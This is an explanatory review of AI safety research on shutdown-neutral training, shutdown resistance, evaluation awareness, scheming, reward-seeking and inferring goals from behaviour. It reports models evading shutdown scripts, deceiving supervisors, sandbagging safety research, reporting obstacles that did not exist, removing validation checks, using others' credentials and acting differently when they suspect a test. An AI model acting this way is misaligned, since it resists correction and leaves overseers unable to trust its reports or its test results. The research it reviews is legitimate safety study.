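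The researchers trained the models on 2,048 written choices from 40 kinds of task. In one task, the model writes a policy memo and can either keep the default shutdown time, for a score of 7 or 6, or request a longer run, for a score of 10 or 8. DReST rewards it for dividing its choices between the 7-point and 10-point options. On 500 new choices about other kinds of task, the probability of choosing a longer run fell from 0.995 to 0.487 for Qwen and from 0.789 to 0.502 for Llama. Both models almost never chose the lower-scoring option at either length.

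A second test of 500 prompts added a price. In this example, the model is drafting a mayor's speech:

| Option | Chance of early shutdown | Score if early | Score if late | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the odds alone | 60% | 4 | 9 | 6.0 |
| Spend time changing the odds | 30% | 3 | 8 | 6.5 |

Changing the odds lowers the score by one point no matter when shutdown comes, but it raises the expected score by making a late shutdown more likely. A model that maximises expected score would therefore change the odds, while a model that meets the designers' condition would not. None of the training prompts involved odds, so this is a distribution shift.

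| Model | Mean probability of paying, before and after training | Share of prompts where paying was the likelier choice, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.62 → 0.30 | 59% → 1% |
| Llama | 0.42 → 0.23 | 53% → 0% |

This result is good evidence that DReST training did something more specific than make the models more random. Added randomness should have moved both probabilities towards 0.5, but Qwen's passed 0.5 and kept falling, and Llama's started below 0.5 and fell further.

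How safe the trained models look depends on which column is used. They would almost never pay if they always gave their likelier answer, but if they sampled their answers, as language models often do, Qwen would pay in about three cases out of ten. Over ten independent opportunities at that rate, it would have about a 97% chance of paying at least once. The theory requires that the agent *never* pays, so the models moved towards the condition but did not meet it.

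Three sets of control prompts tested what the models were responding to. The trained Qwen model behaved roughly as intended. It favoured changing the odds when this improved the score at every run length, was close to indifferent when the change left the score at each length the same, and weakly preferred to leave the odds alone when the change lowered both the expected score and the score at each length. Llama was reluctant to change the odds even when doing so improved the score at every length. Its low rate of accepting a lower score to change the odds may therefore come partly from a general reluctance to interfere with shutdown, which might be welcome in practice but isn't the property the researchers trained for.

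The "before" models had also received no extra training on choices of this form, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the DReST reward from the effect of practice with an ordinary reward. An earlier experiment with a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, included models trained with an ordinary reward as a control. These models chose to influence a human overseer on 91% of 100 prompts, compared with 47% for DReST models. However, the example prompt from that experiment stated that influencing the overseer had the higher expected value, which may have encouraged models trained to collect as much as possible to choose that option.

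### What follows from a property defined by choices

An agent that chooses run lengths at random has, by definition, no preference between them, whatever happens inside its network. Neutrality therefore leaves no question about a hidden motive, unlike coin-collecting in CoinRun.

The definition is also demanding because it covers what the agent *would* choose whenever the options differ in length. An agent that mixes run lengths in every small grid but always chooses the longer run when a large reward is at stake doesn't have the property, and the grid test wouldn't reveal this. This leaves uncertainty about untested situations, which more tests can reduce.

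The grids are very different from the situations that worry the researchers. An agent in a five-by-five grid can't deceive an overseer or copy itself to another computer, so its behaviour shows little about an agent that could. The language models chose between lettered options in a description and did not have to act on their choices. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents and environments are simple and claim only "some early evidence" that the method could work for more advanced agents. They plan to test it in Procgen and on benchmarks where language models operate computers.

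They expect neutrality to be easier to train than good goals. Run length is easy to observe, so the reward is unlikely to be wrong, and the rule is simple, so it may generalise well. If they are right, neutrality could limit the damage from an agent whose other goals are bad. They have not yet compared how well neutrality and other trained properties hold up under the same distribution shifts, and they accept that neutrality would be a poor failsafe if it proved as hard to train as good goals.

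Neutrality also doesn't rule out every way of escaping shutdown. A reply under the LessWrong post about *Towards Shutdownable Agents* concedes that neutrality doesn't guarantee an agent won't create other agents to continue its work. A neutral agent would do this if it looked worthwhile at every possible run length. The reply adds that exact copies would be neutral too, and that people would probably notice because the agent wouldn't give anything up to hide what it was doing.

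### The cost of neutrality

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the method has a high "safety tax", a loss of performance in exchange for safety. Longer runs are often better because the agent can do more good in them, and a neutral agent ignores this. If the coin behind the button were worth 1,000 instead of 4, the agent would still press the button only half the time. Thorstad compares the agent to someone who reasons that he will be better off not having paid his taxes, whether or not he goes to jail for evasion. He ignores that paying would lower his chance of jail, just as a neutral agent ignores the button's effect on the length of its run.

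Thorstad is right that the loss can grow without limit in absolute terms, but it is limited as a proportion. With two run lengths and an even split, the agent always collects at least half of what the best policy would. Losing up to half is still a serious drawback for a commercial product. Cullen and colleagues call the "training tax" small, but they mean that DReST agents need little extra training, which doesn't answer Thorstad's point about performance.

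The researchers reply that the wider world differs from the grids. When an agent can't simply choose how long it runs, a neutral agent should act as if the odds of shutdown were fixed and work as well as it can given those odds. Such an agent could be useful in the ordinary sense, but the researchers have not yet tested this by measuring what neutral agents achieve in total. Thorstad's objection applies to the grid agents, but it is not yet known whether it would apply to a deployed agent.

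### How likely is resistance in the first place?

Whether the tax is justified depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without such training. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) gives one argument that they would, based on a theorem about unseen situations. An agent in a new state can either shut down, which brings the reward $r_{\text{off}}$ once, or go to a state that it can keep revisiting, which brings $r_{\text{on}}$ each time. Let $V>1$ be the number of visits, with later ones counting for less, and let both rewards be positive. Shutting down is best only if $r_{\text{off}}\ge V r_{\text{on}}$. If the two rewards are then swapped, revisiting brings $V r_{\text{off}}$, which is more than the $r_{\text{on}}$ from shutting down, so shutting down is no longer best.

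Training never reached these states, so both versions of the reward function fit the training data equally well. If the agent is equally likely to have learned either, the chance that it will favour shutdown is at most one in two. With ten states that it could keep revisiting, the chance is at most one in eleven.

Thorstad rejects the assumption that every reward function consistent with training is equally likely. An agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes will probably not steal an albino snake either, even if it has never seen one. Held-out results support him, since agents regularly do much better on new levels than they could if training didn't constrain their behaviour there. But CoinRun agents also carried over what they had learned, which led them to run past the coin. Thorstad's objection undermines the theorem's probabilities, but training still underspecifies the reward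 function.

The experimental evidence of resistance is also mixed. Thorstad discusses a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the models were told to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when it was told that this instruction took priority over any other.

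Researchers at Google DeepMind then told three leading models that complying meant continuing to ask for the next problem, and the models stopped resisting shutdown. This suggests that much of the original behaviour came from conflicting instructions to finish the task and to accept shutdown. Thorstad adds that the study involved one task, in which continuing did no serious harm. Its results are weak evidence that models would resist shutdown in a catastrophe, but they show that a small change in wording can reverse the result of a shutdown test.

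## Language models trained by reinforcement learning, which may recognise a test

The agents in CoinRun and the mazes couldn't recognise that they were being tested. A moved coin only gave them an unfamiliar image. Large language models were trained on text about benchmarks, safety tests and training methods, and many write out their reasoning before they act. When such a model is given a strange task, it can consider whether someone invented the task as a test. Evaluation awareness is a model's judgement, right or wrong, that it is being tested.

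It matters for held-out tests because grading accompanies everything a model does in reinforcement learning. "Keep promises" and "keep promises when someone may be grading" earn the same reward on every training task, just as seeking the coin and running to the right did in CoinRun. Researchers could separate those two by moving the coin. Here they would need a task that the model doesn't take for a test, and a new topic or new tools won't guarantee that. A model that has never handled a factory's safety logs may still recognise a story about falsifying them as the kind of thing safety researchers write. (The next section covers a theorem about policies that can detect tests.)

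Suppose a model takes a share $a$ of its episodes for tests, and misbehaves at rate $m_1$ in those and $m_0$ in the rest. Its overall rate of misbehaviour is

$$a\,m_1+(1-a)\,m_0.$$

In a constructed example, $m_1$ is 1% and $m_0$ is 20%. If the model recognises 90% of tests but suspects a test in only 5% of its real work, testers will measure a rate of 2.9%, but the rate in real work will be about 19%. Running ten times as many tests would only give them a more precise estimate of the 2.9%.

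### What models write about their graders

Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied how this kind of reasoning develops in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, published on OpenAI's alignment blog in March 2026. They compared checkpoints (copies of the network saved at different points in a run) from one stage of the reinforcement learning that produced o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. This stage trained the model only for capability and came before any safety training.

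On tests of whether the model would act as its developers intended, the share of samples in which it wrote that this might be an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although its training had included no such tests. The share stayed at zero throughout on tests of ordinary capability, so the model had not simply begun to write this in every kind of test.

The researchers also counted a broader kind of reasoning, which they call metagaming: any reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story the task tells. It increased on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in one test, Log Falsification, metagaming rose steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same. (In that test, the model records values above a permitted limit and faces penalties unless it falsifies them.)

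Alignment training came later, and its effects varied between tests. In a test with an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only slightly between the last capability checkpoint and the released o3, from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a question-answering test where the model learns that a high score will block its deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In Log Falsification, misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7% and metagaming from 54.9% to 2.7%. Despite this apparent success, Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether o3 had learned to act well for the right reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

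Checking only a model's written reasoning can miss many cases in which it is aware of a grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report on its model Claude Opus 4.8. A monitor of the network's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some in which the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In the paper's own tests of two o3 checkpoints, the models reasoned in writing about a grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%.

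Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that evaluation awareness in Chinese models rose from almost none to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

### Training models not to act covertly

In their anti-scheming study, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models for deception, tested whether honesty learned in training would carry over to new situations. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines scheming as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing some other agenda. The researchers measured covert actions, which are easier to observe and which they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task.

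Versions of o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, were trained to read a short set of principles and reason about them before acting. The first principle forbids covert actions and strategic deception, and another forbids making exceptions in unfamiliar situations. The training combined supervised examples with reinforcement learning, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment*.

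The test consisted of 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments. Different researchers built them independently, using different methods and aiming at different uses, to keep them unlike the training tasks. This is a much harder test than new levels from the same generator. Covert actions fell roughly thirtyfold, from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

The improvement was much smaller on a set of conversations that resembled real ChatGPT use, where the training cut deception by a little more than half, from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI warns that the two results aren't directly comparable, because the researchers measured them differently, and says it doesn't fully understand why the second reduction was smaller. One possible reason is that the models recognised the 26 evaluations as tests more easily.

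To see whether recognising a test affected the models' behaviour, the researchers edited the models' written reasoning. Covert actions became more common when they removed remarks about being in a test and less common when they added them. This is better evidence of a cause than a correlation would be, because they changed one feature and watched the effect, as earlier experimenters had done with walls and coins. The anti-scheming training had also made the models more aware of tests, so some of the fall in covert actions after the training may not carry over to real use.

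Suppose that the training changed only how often o3 recognised a test, and that o3 never acted covertly when it did. The rate of covert actions would then be proportional to the share of tests o3 failed to recognise, and that share would have to fall to about a thirty-second of its former size to explain the whole drop in covert actions. If o3 had recognised a fifth of the tests before training, it would have to recognise about 97.5% of them afterwards. That would be a very large change, so the training probably altered the model's behaviour in other ways too. But the calculation isn't conclusive, because nobody has a reliable measure of how often a model recognises a test without writing that it has.

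Other experiments in the study give more direct reasons for caution when a model passes a test. The Decoder reports that the researchers planted a hidden goal in one model, which was to sabotage a hypothetical GPT-5. Alignment training suppressed the sabotage, but adversarial prompts brought it back. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model for safety and then for performance alone. After the performance training, covert actions increased again and the model referred to its principles less often. A test run straight after the safety training would therefore have poorly predicted the model's later behaviour.

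### When the grader's approval is the goal

A model may also learn to aim at whatever earns reward from its grader, the automated process that scores its output. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, call this disposition reward-seeking and define it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and is guided by its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The definition covers models that seek approval for its own sake and models that seek it only to protect some other goal.

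Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking, which means earning reward through unintended shortcuts, such as editing the unit tests that check a program. A model can learn such a shortcut as a habit without thinking about graders, and a reward-seeker may behave perfectly for as long as the grader rewards it for doing so.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a companion article by the same researchers, gives a small example in which a user asked a late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number. The prompt also contained an apparently stray block of data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

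Stating the grader's preference in the prompt isn't a reliable way to test a model, because a capable model may not believe the statement or may recognise a trap. When the prompt described a grader whose preference conflicted with the user's, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and wrote its code the way the user wanted. It may have done this because it cares about users, or because it thought the real grader would reward siding with them.

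Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs before the test began. They used synthetic document fine-tuning, which meant training the model on invented news articles, memos, manuals and academic papers written as though some claim were true. They used about 4,600 documents for each invented world. The documents described what someone rewards or prefers but never showed an AI model acting on it, because a model could have imitated such examples without its behaviour depending on anyone's preferences.

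The first claims concerned Python style choices with no right answer, such as whether to build a list with a compact expression called a list comprehension or with an explicit loop. The documents might state that OpenAI's grader rewards comprehensions while users prefer loops. Other versions replaced the users' preference with that of OpenAI's leadership or with a fictional EU law. The researchers expected the law to matter least and included it as a control.

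### Two opposed beliefs, two copies

Let $G$ be the grader, $D$ the rival authority and $f$ a feature such as using comprehensions, with $\neg f$ as its opposite. The researchers make two copies of a model. One learns that $G$ wants $f$ and $D$ wants $\neg f$, and the other learns the reverse. If $R$ is the share of outputs with feature $f$, then

$$\text{grader gap}=R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f).$$

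A positive gap means that the model favours what the grader wants. The second copy controls for habit. A model that writes comprehensions 90% of the time, whatever anyone wants, would seem to favour the grader if only the first copy were used, but its gap is zero.

The rival's opposite preference addresses a different problem, which Højmark and colleagues call belief transfer. A model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that users like it too. The table shows the gaps, in percentage points, for three idealised models.

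| Model | Documents describe only the grader | Documents set the grader against users |
|---|---|---|
| Always writes comprehensions | 0 | 0 |
| Serves users, and assumes they share the grader's taste unless told otherwise | +100 | −100 |
| Serves the grader | +100 | +100 |

When the documents are only about the grader, the second and third models behave identically. Belief transfer also occurred in an early experiment, in which the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that EU law favoured comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership must endorse EU law, so it wrote comprehensions.

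For most results, the researchers convert each rate to log-odds before subtracting. If $R_1$ is the rate in the first copy and $R_2$ the rate in the second, the gap becomes

$$\ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1}-\ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}.$$

This keeps a feature that is already very common or very rare from hiding the effect, since its rate has little room to move.

### The gap over an o3 training run

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from the same capability-only stage of o3's training. They fine-tuned 36 models per checkpoint, one for each combination of three style features, six pairs of authorities and two directions. They tested each model on 14 sets of coding tasks.

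On average, the gap in the grader's favour rose from the early checkpoints to the late ones against all three rivals. The gaps between other pairs, such as users and leadership, stayed flat or changed much less. The rise was clear on short Python problems and on a task about keeping a promise. It was smaller, and the evidence was mixed, on a set of moral dilemmas and a set of longer programming exercises.

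One possible explanation is that later checkpoints absorb the documents better. The flat gaps for other pairs are only weak evidence against this, because a model indifferent between users and leadership would show a gap near zero however well it had learned their preferences. The researchers separately examined this explanation and several others, including longer reasoning, and found that none accounted for the change.

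A second set of documents concerned honesty instead of style. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The models then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that they needed for the task.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader wanted completion | Broke the promise when the grader wanted honesty | Gap |
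|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In log-odds, the gaps are about 0.7 and 4.2. The late checkpoint kept its promise when it believed that the grader favoured honesty, even though its documents described leaders who preferred a finished task. In one transcript from the opposite condition, it recalled that the leaders treated broken commitments as serious failures, but reasoned that the grader would fail an unfinished task. It called its own plan "explicit deception" and went ahead with it. The researchers picked this transcript for its clarity. The difference between checkpoints also appeared in Log Falsification.

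These results show why comparing a fine-tuned copy with the original model wouldn't be enough. Both copies of the early checkpoint broke the promise much less often than the checkpoint did before fine-tuning. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made honesty more prominent whichever side favoured it. Comparing the two copies with each other removes most of that effect.

The checkpoints are not the o3 that customers used, which had safety training. The result comes from one run of one family of models.

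### Checks on models with known dispositions

Nobody knows which authority an ordinary model favours, so a large grader gap could come from a fault in the method. Højmark and colleagues checked this by training three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python problems, the gaps favoured the intended authority every time. For example, when choosing between comprehensions and loops, the model trained to please the grader favoured the grader over users by 81 points.

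The user-pleasing model was an exception on the other three sets of tasks, where it slightly favoured the grader over users. The researchers think this is because it had learned its role least well and started from a base model that already leaned towards the grader. They are probably right, since training had moved the gaps towards users. But a tester who did not know a model's disposition could not tell whether a small gap came from a weak preference or a weak measurement. A change in the gap between two versions of a model is therefore more trustworthy than the size of a single gap.

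Two models from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, provided a more independent check. Redwood had trained them by reinforcement learning on coding tasks, rewarding any solution that passed the unit tests, and both learned to edit the tests. The grader gap for comprehensions, averaged over the three rivals, was 33 points for the unmodified gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the reward-hacking version. For Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, it rose only from 2 points to 15. Redwood had already noticed that reward hacking was weaker in the Kimi model. Since the documents never mentioned the models' particular exploits, the larger gaps suggest that the models had learned something more general than those exploits.

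### What the measurement assumes

The method assumes that the model comes to believe the documents and uses those beliefs during the task. Højmark and colleagues found that models could often recall a claim when asked directly but failed to use it in more complex environments. A gap near zero may therefore mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that it didn't use what the documents said. The researchers had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, so a null result on a new model would be hard to interpret.

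It also assumes that fine-tuning changes only the intended beliefs, although the researchers didn't compare the original and fine-tuned models broadly on unrelated prompts. The documents about the two authorities must also be equally believable. A model might discount the documents about a company's executives issuing a strict policy on quotation marks because the idea is odd. This could inflate the gap at a single checkpoint but not the rise between checkpoints, because the documents were the same at each one.

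Even a perfect measurement would cover only the authorities it compared, and the model might give more weight to something else, such as OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour. Most of the tasks were also short programming problems, unlike the long projects where a reward-seeking model could do the most damage.

With this method, the prompt no longer contains a suspicious statement about the model's grader, but a future model might still recognise the test by noticing that someone has altered its beliefs, and then hide its preferences. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a follow-up to the paper, includes the question of whether there are better ways to change a model's beliefs.

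### Comparing tests with real work

The most direct way to find out whether a model's recognition of a test distorts the results is to compare them with its behaviour in ordinary use. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen did this at OpenAI in November 2026, and Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives their figures. They tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with behaviour in roughly similar situations from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

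All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. They wrote that they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. If models simply behaved better when they recognised a test, they should have done better in the test.

The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, presumably because they treated the genuine warning as a trick. The models made these guesses themselves, so some situations may have encouraged both the wrong guess and the wrong action. The tests were also only approximately matched to real cases.

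A different model cheated less when told it was being tested, which is the result people usually fear. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat. Adding a line at the start of the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut cheating from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated 57% of the time without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the work very tentative, and tested only the most telling change from an earlier set of experiments. The line may also have worked partly as a reminder to behave.

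Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10% of runs across the author's whole benchmark, compared with about 30% for the next best model, but it did cheat on a programming task that nobody had designed as a trap. A single task is weak evidence, but this result is what we would expect if the model had learned to recognise this kind of trap.

Recognising a test made behaviour worse in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports OpenAI's account that the models became focused on solving the evaluation and tried to get information about it. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated independently and found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scorer worked. This fits reward-seeking, although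 an agent could also study a scorer because it was unsure what the task required.

In its 2026 risk report, which Business Standard summarises, Anthropic accepts that models may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers currently believe. A model might also deliberately underperform in a test of dangerous abilities, so a low score may not mean it lacks them. Anthropic now builds some scenarios from real internal transcripts to make them more realistic, but it doesn't think realism is enough.

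### Faults that tests still find

When a model recognises a test, this weakens the evidence from a pass more than the evidence from a failure. A model that breaks a rule while suspecting a test has still broken a rule, unless it misunderstood the test, as some models did in the study of warnings. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal alignment tests. According to Reuters, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. This result counted against a release without anyone having to prove that the tests were undetectable.

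OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) adds, in defence of tests, that the models that scored better in the test in the study of warnings also tended to do better in real use. The test was therefore useful for comparing models, even though their scores did not match how they did in real use. The ranking is uncertain because there were only six models, but a developer choosing between two versions often needs to know only which is better.

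OpenAI also uses AI agents to search for misbehaviour, giving them a large amount of computing power. The agents change the task after each attempt based on how the model responded. In these audits, models used other people's credentials, removed validation checks that blocked their progress, and fabricated records to replace lost data without telling the user. Fixed tests may not have covered these faults, so OpenAI turns confirmed findings into new fixed tests.

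Developers can also build tests from incidents in real use. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that it had paused internal use of a new model after several incidents and built adversarial tests from the failures. The company says that doing better on these tests led to safer behaviour in actual use. But it had also rebuilt its monitoring and trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks, so outsiders can't tell how much each measure contributed.

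thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes OpenAI's report that its researchers had seen Astra, while helping with safety research, abandon working solutions and report obstacles that didn't exist. Monitors had not flagged this as misalignment, and Astra's written reasoning usually contained no obvious decision to underperform. The researchers then tested Astra on matched coding tasks with different descriptions. It completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme when the task was described as safety research, and about 16% when it was described as capability research.

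Telling Astra to be careful increased the difference by half. OpenAI researcher Marcus Williams suggests that the model may find such tasks dubious but not want to refuse them openly, and says there is no evidence that it underperformed strategically. The paired test shows that the description affects performance, whatever the motive.

OpenAI says that its decisions about training and release draw on much more than test scores, and its agreements with outside assessors follow the same approach. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months inside OpenAI examining whether its models could covertly work against their developers. Apollo will assess four claims:

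- Training gave the models no incentive to subvert oversight.
- Strong tests and adversarial probing do not bring out subversion.
- The models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Researchers would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

Only the second claim is mainly about behaviour in tests. For the other claims, Apollo will have access to training data, checkpoints, monitoring systems and the researchers who know how the models were made. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from them, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable.

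## What can be proved about inferring goals from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out which reward function an observed policy maximises. A single environment rarely gives a unique answer, because infinitely many reward functions can make the same policy optimal. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) divides this ambiguity into two kinds and proves that new environments can remove one of them.

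### Differences in form and differences in behaviour

Some reward functions differ only in form. An agent paid in cents has the same best policy as one paid in dollars, and a bonus that arrives in every state gives it no reason to prefer any of them. Let $R(s)$ be the reward for arriving in state $s$. Amin and Singh prove that for any positive number $\alpha$ and any constant $c$, the reward functions

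$$R(s)\quad\text{and}\quad \alpha R(s)+c$$

make the same policies optimal in every environment with those states. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 therefore express the same goal as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. No experiment can distinguish them, but nobody needs to, because the agent would behave identically anyway. (The result is for an agent that goes on collecting rewards indefinitely. In a game that ends at the coin, a bonus for every step would give the agent a reason to delay.)

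A constant reward function makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with anything an agent does, and no experiment can exclude it. Amin and Singh therefore require a method to find the true reward function, up to differences in form, only when that function isn't constant.

Other reward functions lead to different behaviour, but only in situations that nobody has observed yet. Amin and Singh call this experimental unidentifiability. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may value only x, or it may also value a square y a little and pass through y when that adds no steps. Moving the walls can show which is true. If the agent goes to y when y is 4 steps away and x is 11, it must value y, and the distances indicate how much it values y compared with x. Similarly, nobody can tell the corridor policy that heads for the coin from the one that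 heads for the wall until someone moves the coin.

An experimenter with complete control over where each action leads would need few environments to work out how much an agent values each state. To find the most valuable state, the experimenter pairs the states and lets the agent either stay where it is or move to the other state in its pair. One environment can contain all the pairs, so each experiment halves the number of candidates. The same procedure finds the least valuable state. For each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states, and the experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent's choice flips. With 100 states, about 21 experiments would determine every value to within 1% of the range.

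Real experimenters have less control. Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls in a 10-by-10 maze, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, even the best method they tried misjudged some square by more than 5 points on average. Their alternative picks each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses multiple tasks to resolve the ambiguity, and contrasts this with earlier work that only tried to imitate good behaviour in the given environments.

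These results assume that the agent acts optimally for the same reward function in every environment, which trained agents often don't do. In the maze game with the yellow gem and the red line, shrinking the image often erased the line, so an observer who assumed optimal behaviour would have mistaken the agent's inability to see the line for a preference. If an agent's choices fit no single goal, the constant reward function may be the only one not ruled out. That would be a sign that the assumption had failed, but poor evidence that the agent was indifferent to everything.

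### When the agent's beliefs are unknown

Amin and Singh's observer knows how each environment works, and an agent that always acts optimally must behave as if it does too. In an unfamiliar situation, an agent may instead act on beliefs that nobody has been able to check. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how well an observer could predict the agent's choices in that case, even if the observer knows the agent's goal.

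They assume that the agent acts as though it had an internal causal model of the world and chose whatever that model rates best. The observer has data on decisions and their results in the training environment, but can't see the model. The agent is *grounded* in that environment if its model correctly predicts the effects of every decision there. If $V$ stands for all the observed variables, $P_d$ for their true distribution after decision $d$, and $\hat P_d$ for the distribution in the agent's model, grounding means

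$$\hat P_d(V)=P_d(V)\quad\text{for every decision } d.$$

This assumption is reasonable for an agent that has trained successfully in an environment and tried all the options there. It does not determine what the model predicts once something changes.

In their medical example, an AI chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. Blood pressure, coded as 0 or 1, also affects whether the patient gets better. Patients come in five equally common types, which neither the AI nor the observer can see. The AI will now treat people who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at 1. In the table, each pair of entries gives the results of treatments 0 and 1, in that order.

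| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Result in training | Pressure fixed at 1, model A | Pressure fixed at 1, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Ill, well | Ill, well | Ill, well |
| 2 | 0 | Ill, well | Ill, ill | Well, ill |
| 3 | 0 | Well, ill | Ill, well | Well, ill |
| 4 | 1 | Well, well | Well, well | Well, well |
| 5 | 0 | Ill, ill | Ill, well | Well, ill |
| Share who get well | | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

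Models A and B agree with all the training data, and an AI with either model would prefer treatment 1 in training. With blood pressure fixed at 1, an AI with model A would still choose treatment 1, expecting it to help 80% of patients, compared with 20% for treatment 0. An AI with model B would switch to treatment 0, expecting it to help 80%, compared with 40% for treatment 1. The models disagree only about patients whose blood pressure was 0 in training. No amount of data from the old environment would show which model the AI has, because it doesn't include what happens to those patients when their pressure is 1.

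Bellot and colleagues call an agent *weakly predictable* under a change if the observer can rule out at least one decision, whichever of the possible internal models the agent has. It is *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one. Weak predictability could be enough for safety if the observer can rule out the dangerous decision.

Their main theorem shows when this is possible. Suppose the change fixes a variable $Z$ at the value $z$, and let $Y$ be 1 for a good outcome and 0 for a bad one. If the agent observes nothing else about the case, the observer can rule out decision $d^*$ exactly when some other decision $d$ satisfies

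$$P_d(z,Y=1)\;>\;P_{d^*}(z,Y=1)+1-P_{d^*}(z).$$

The left side is the worst case for $d$, in which it fails for everyone whose $Z$ was not already $z$. The right side is the best case for $d^*$, in which it works for all those people. If the worst case for $d$ beats the best case for $d^*$, every grounded model prefers $d$. If no decision passes this test, some grounded model makes $d^*$ the best choice, or at least as good as any alternative. The general version allows any outcome between 0 and 1 and takes account of what the agent observes, $c$. For each decision $d$, let $q_d$ be the probability in training of both $c$ and $z$, $m_d$ the average outcome in those cases, and $u_d$ the probability that $Z$ was not $z$. The observer can rule out $d^*$ exactly when some other decision $d$ satisfies

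$$\frac{m_d\,q_d}{q_d+u_d}>\frac{m_{d^*}\,q_{d^*}+u_{d^*}}{q_{d^*}+u_{d^*}}.$$

For the medical AI, the worst and best cases are 0.2 and 0.8 for treatment 0, and 0.4 and 1 for treatment 1. Each treatment's best case is higher than the other's worst case, so the observer can't rule out either one.

The condition is very hard to meet for rare situations. If the decision doesn't affect $Z$, the worst case for $d$ is at most $P(z)$ and the best case for $d^*$ is at least $1-P(z)$. The observer can therefore rule out a decision only if $Z$ had the value $z$ in more than half of the training cases. However, the theorem allows for every causal model that fits the data, including very strange ones. Bellot and colleagues show that the bounds tighten if the agent is also grounded in other environments, or if the observer knows something about the causal structure.

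Weaker assumptions make the bounds looser. The next table gives the smallest possible advantage of each treatment over the other in the agent's model. The observer can rule out a treatment only if the other treatment's figure is above zero.

| What the observer can assume | Treatment 1 over 0 | Treatment 0 over 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The model is exactly right about training, and pressure is fixed at 1 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
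| The same, but the model may be slightly wrong about training | −0.55 | −0.88 |
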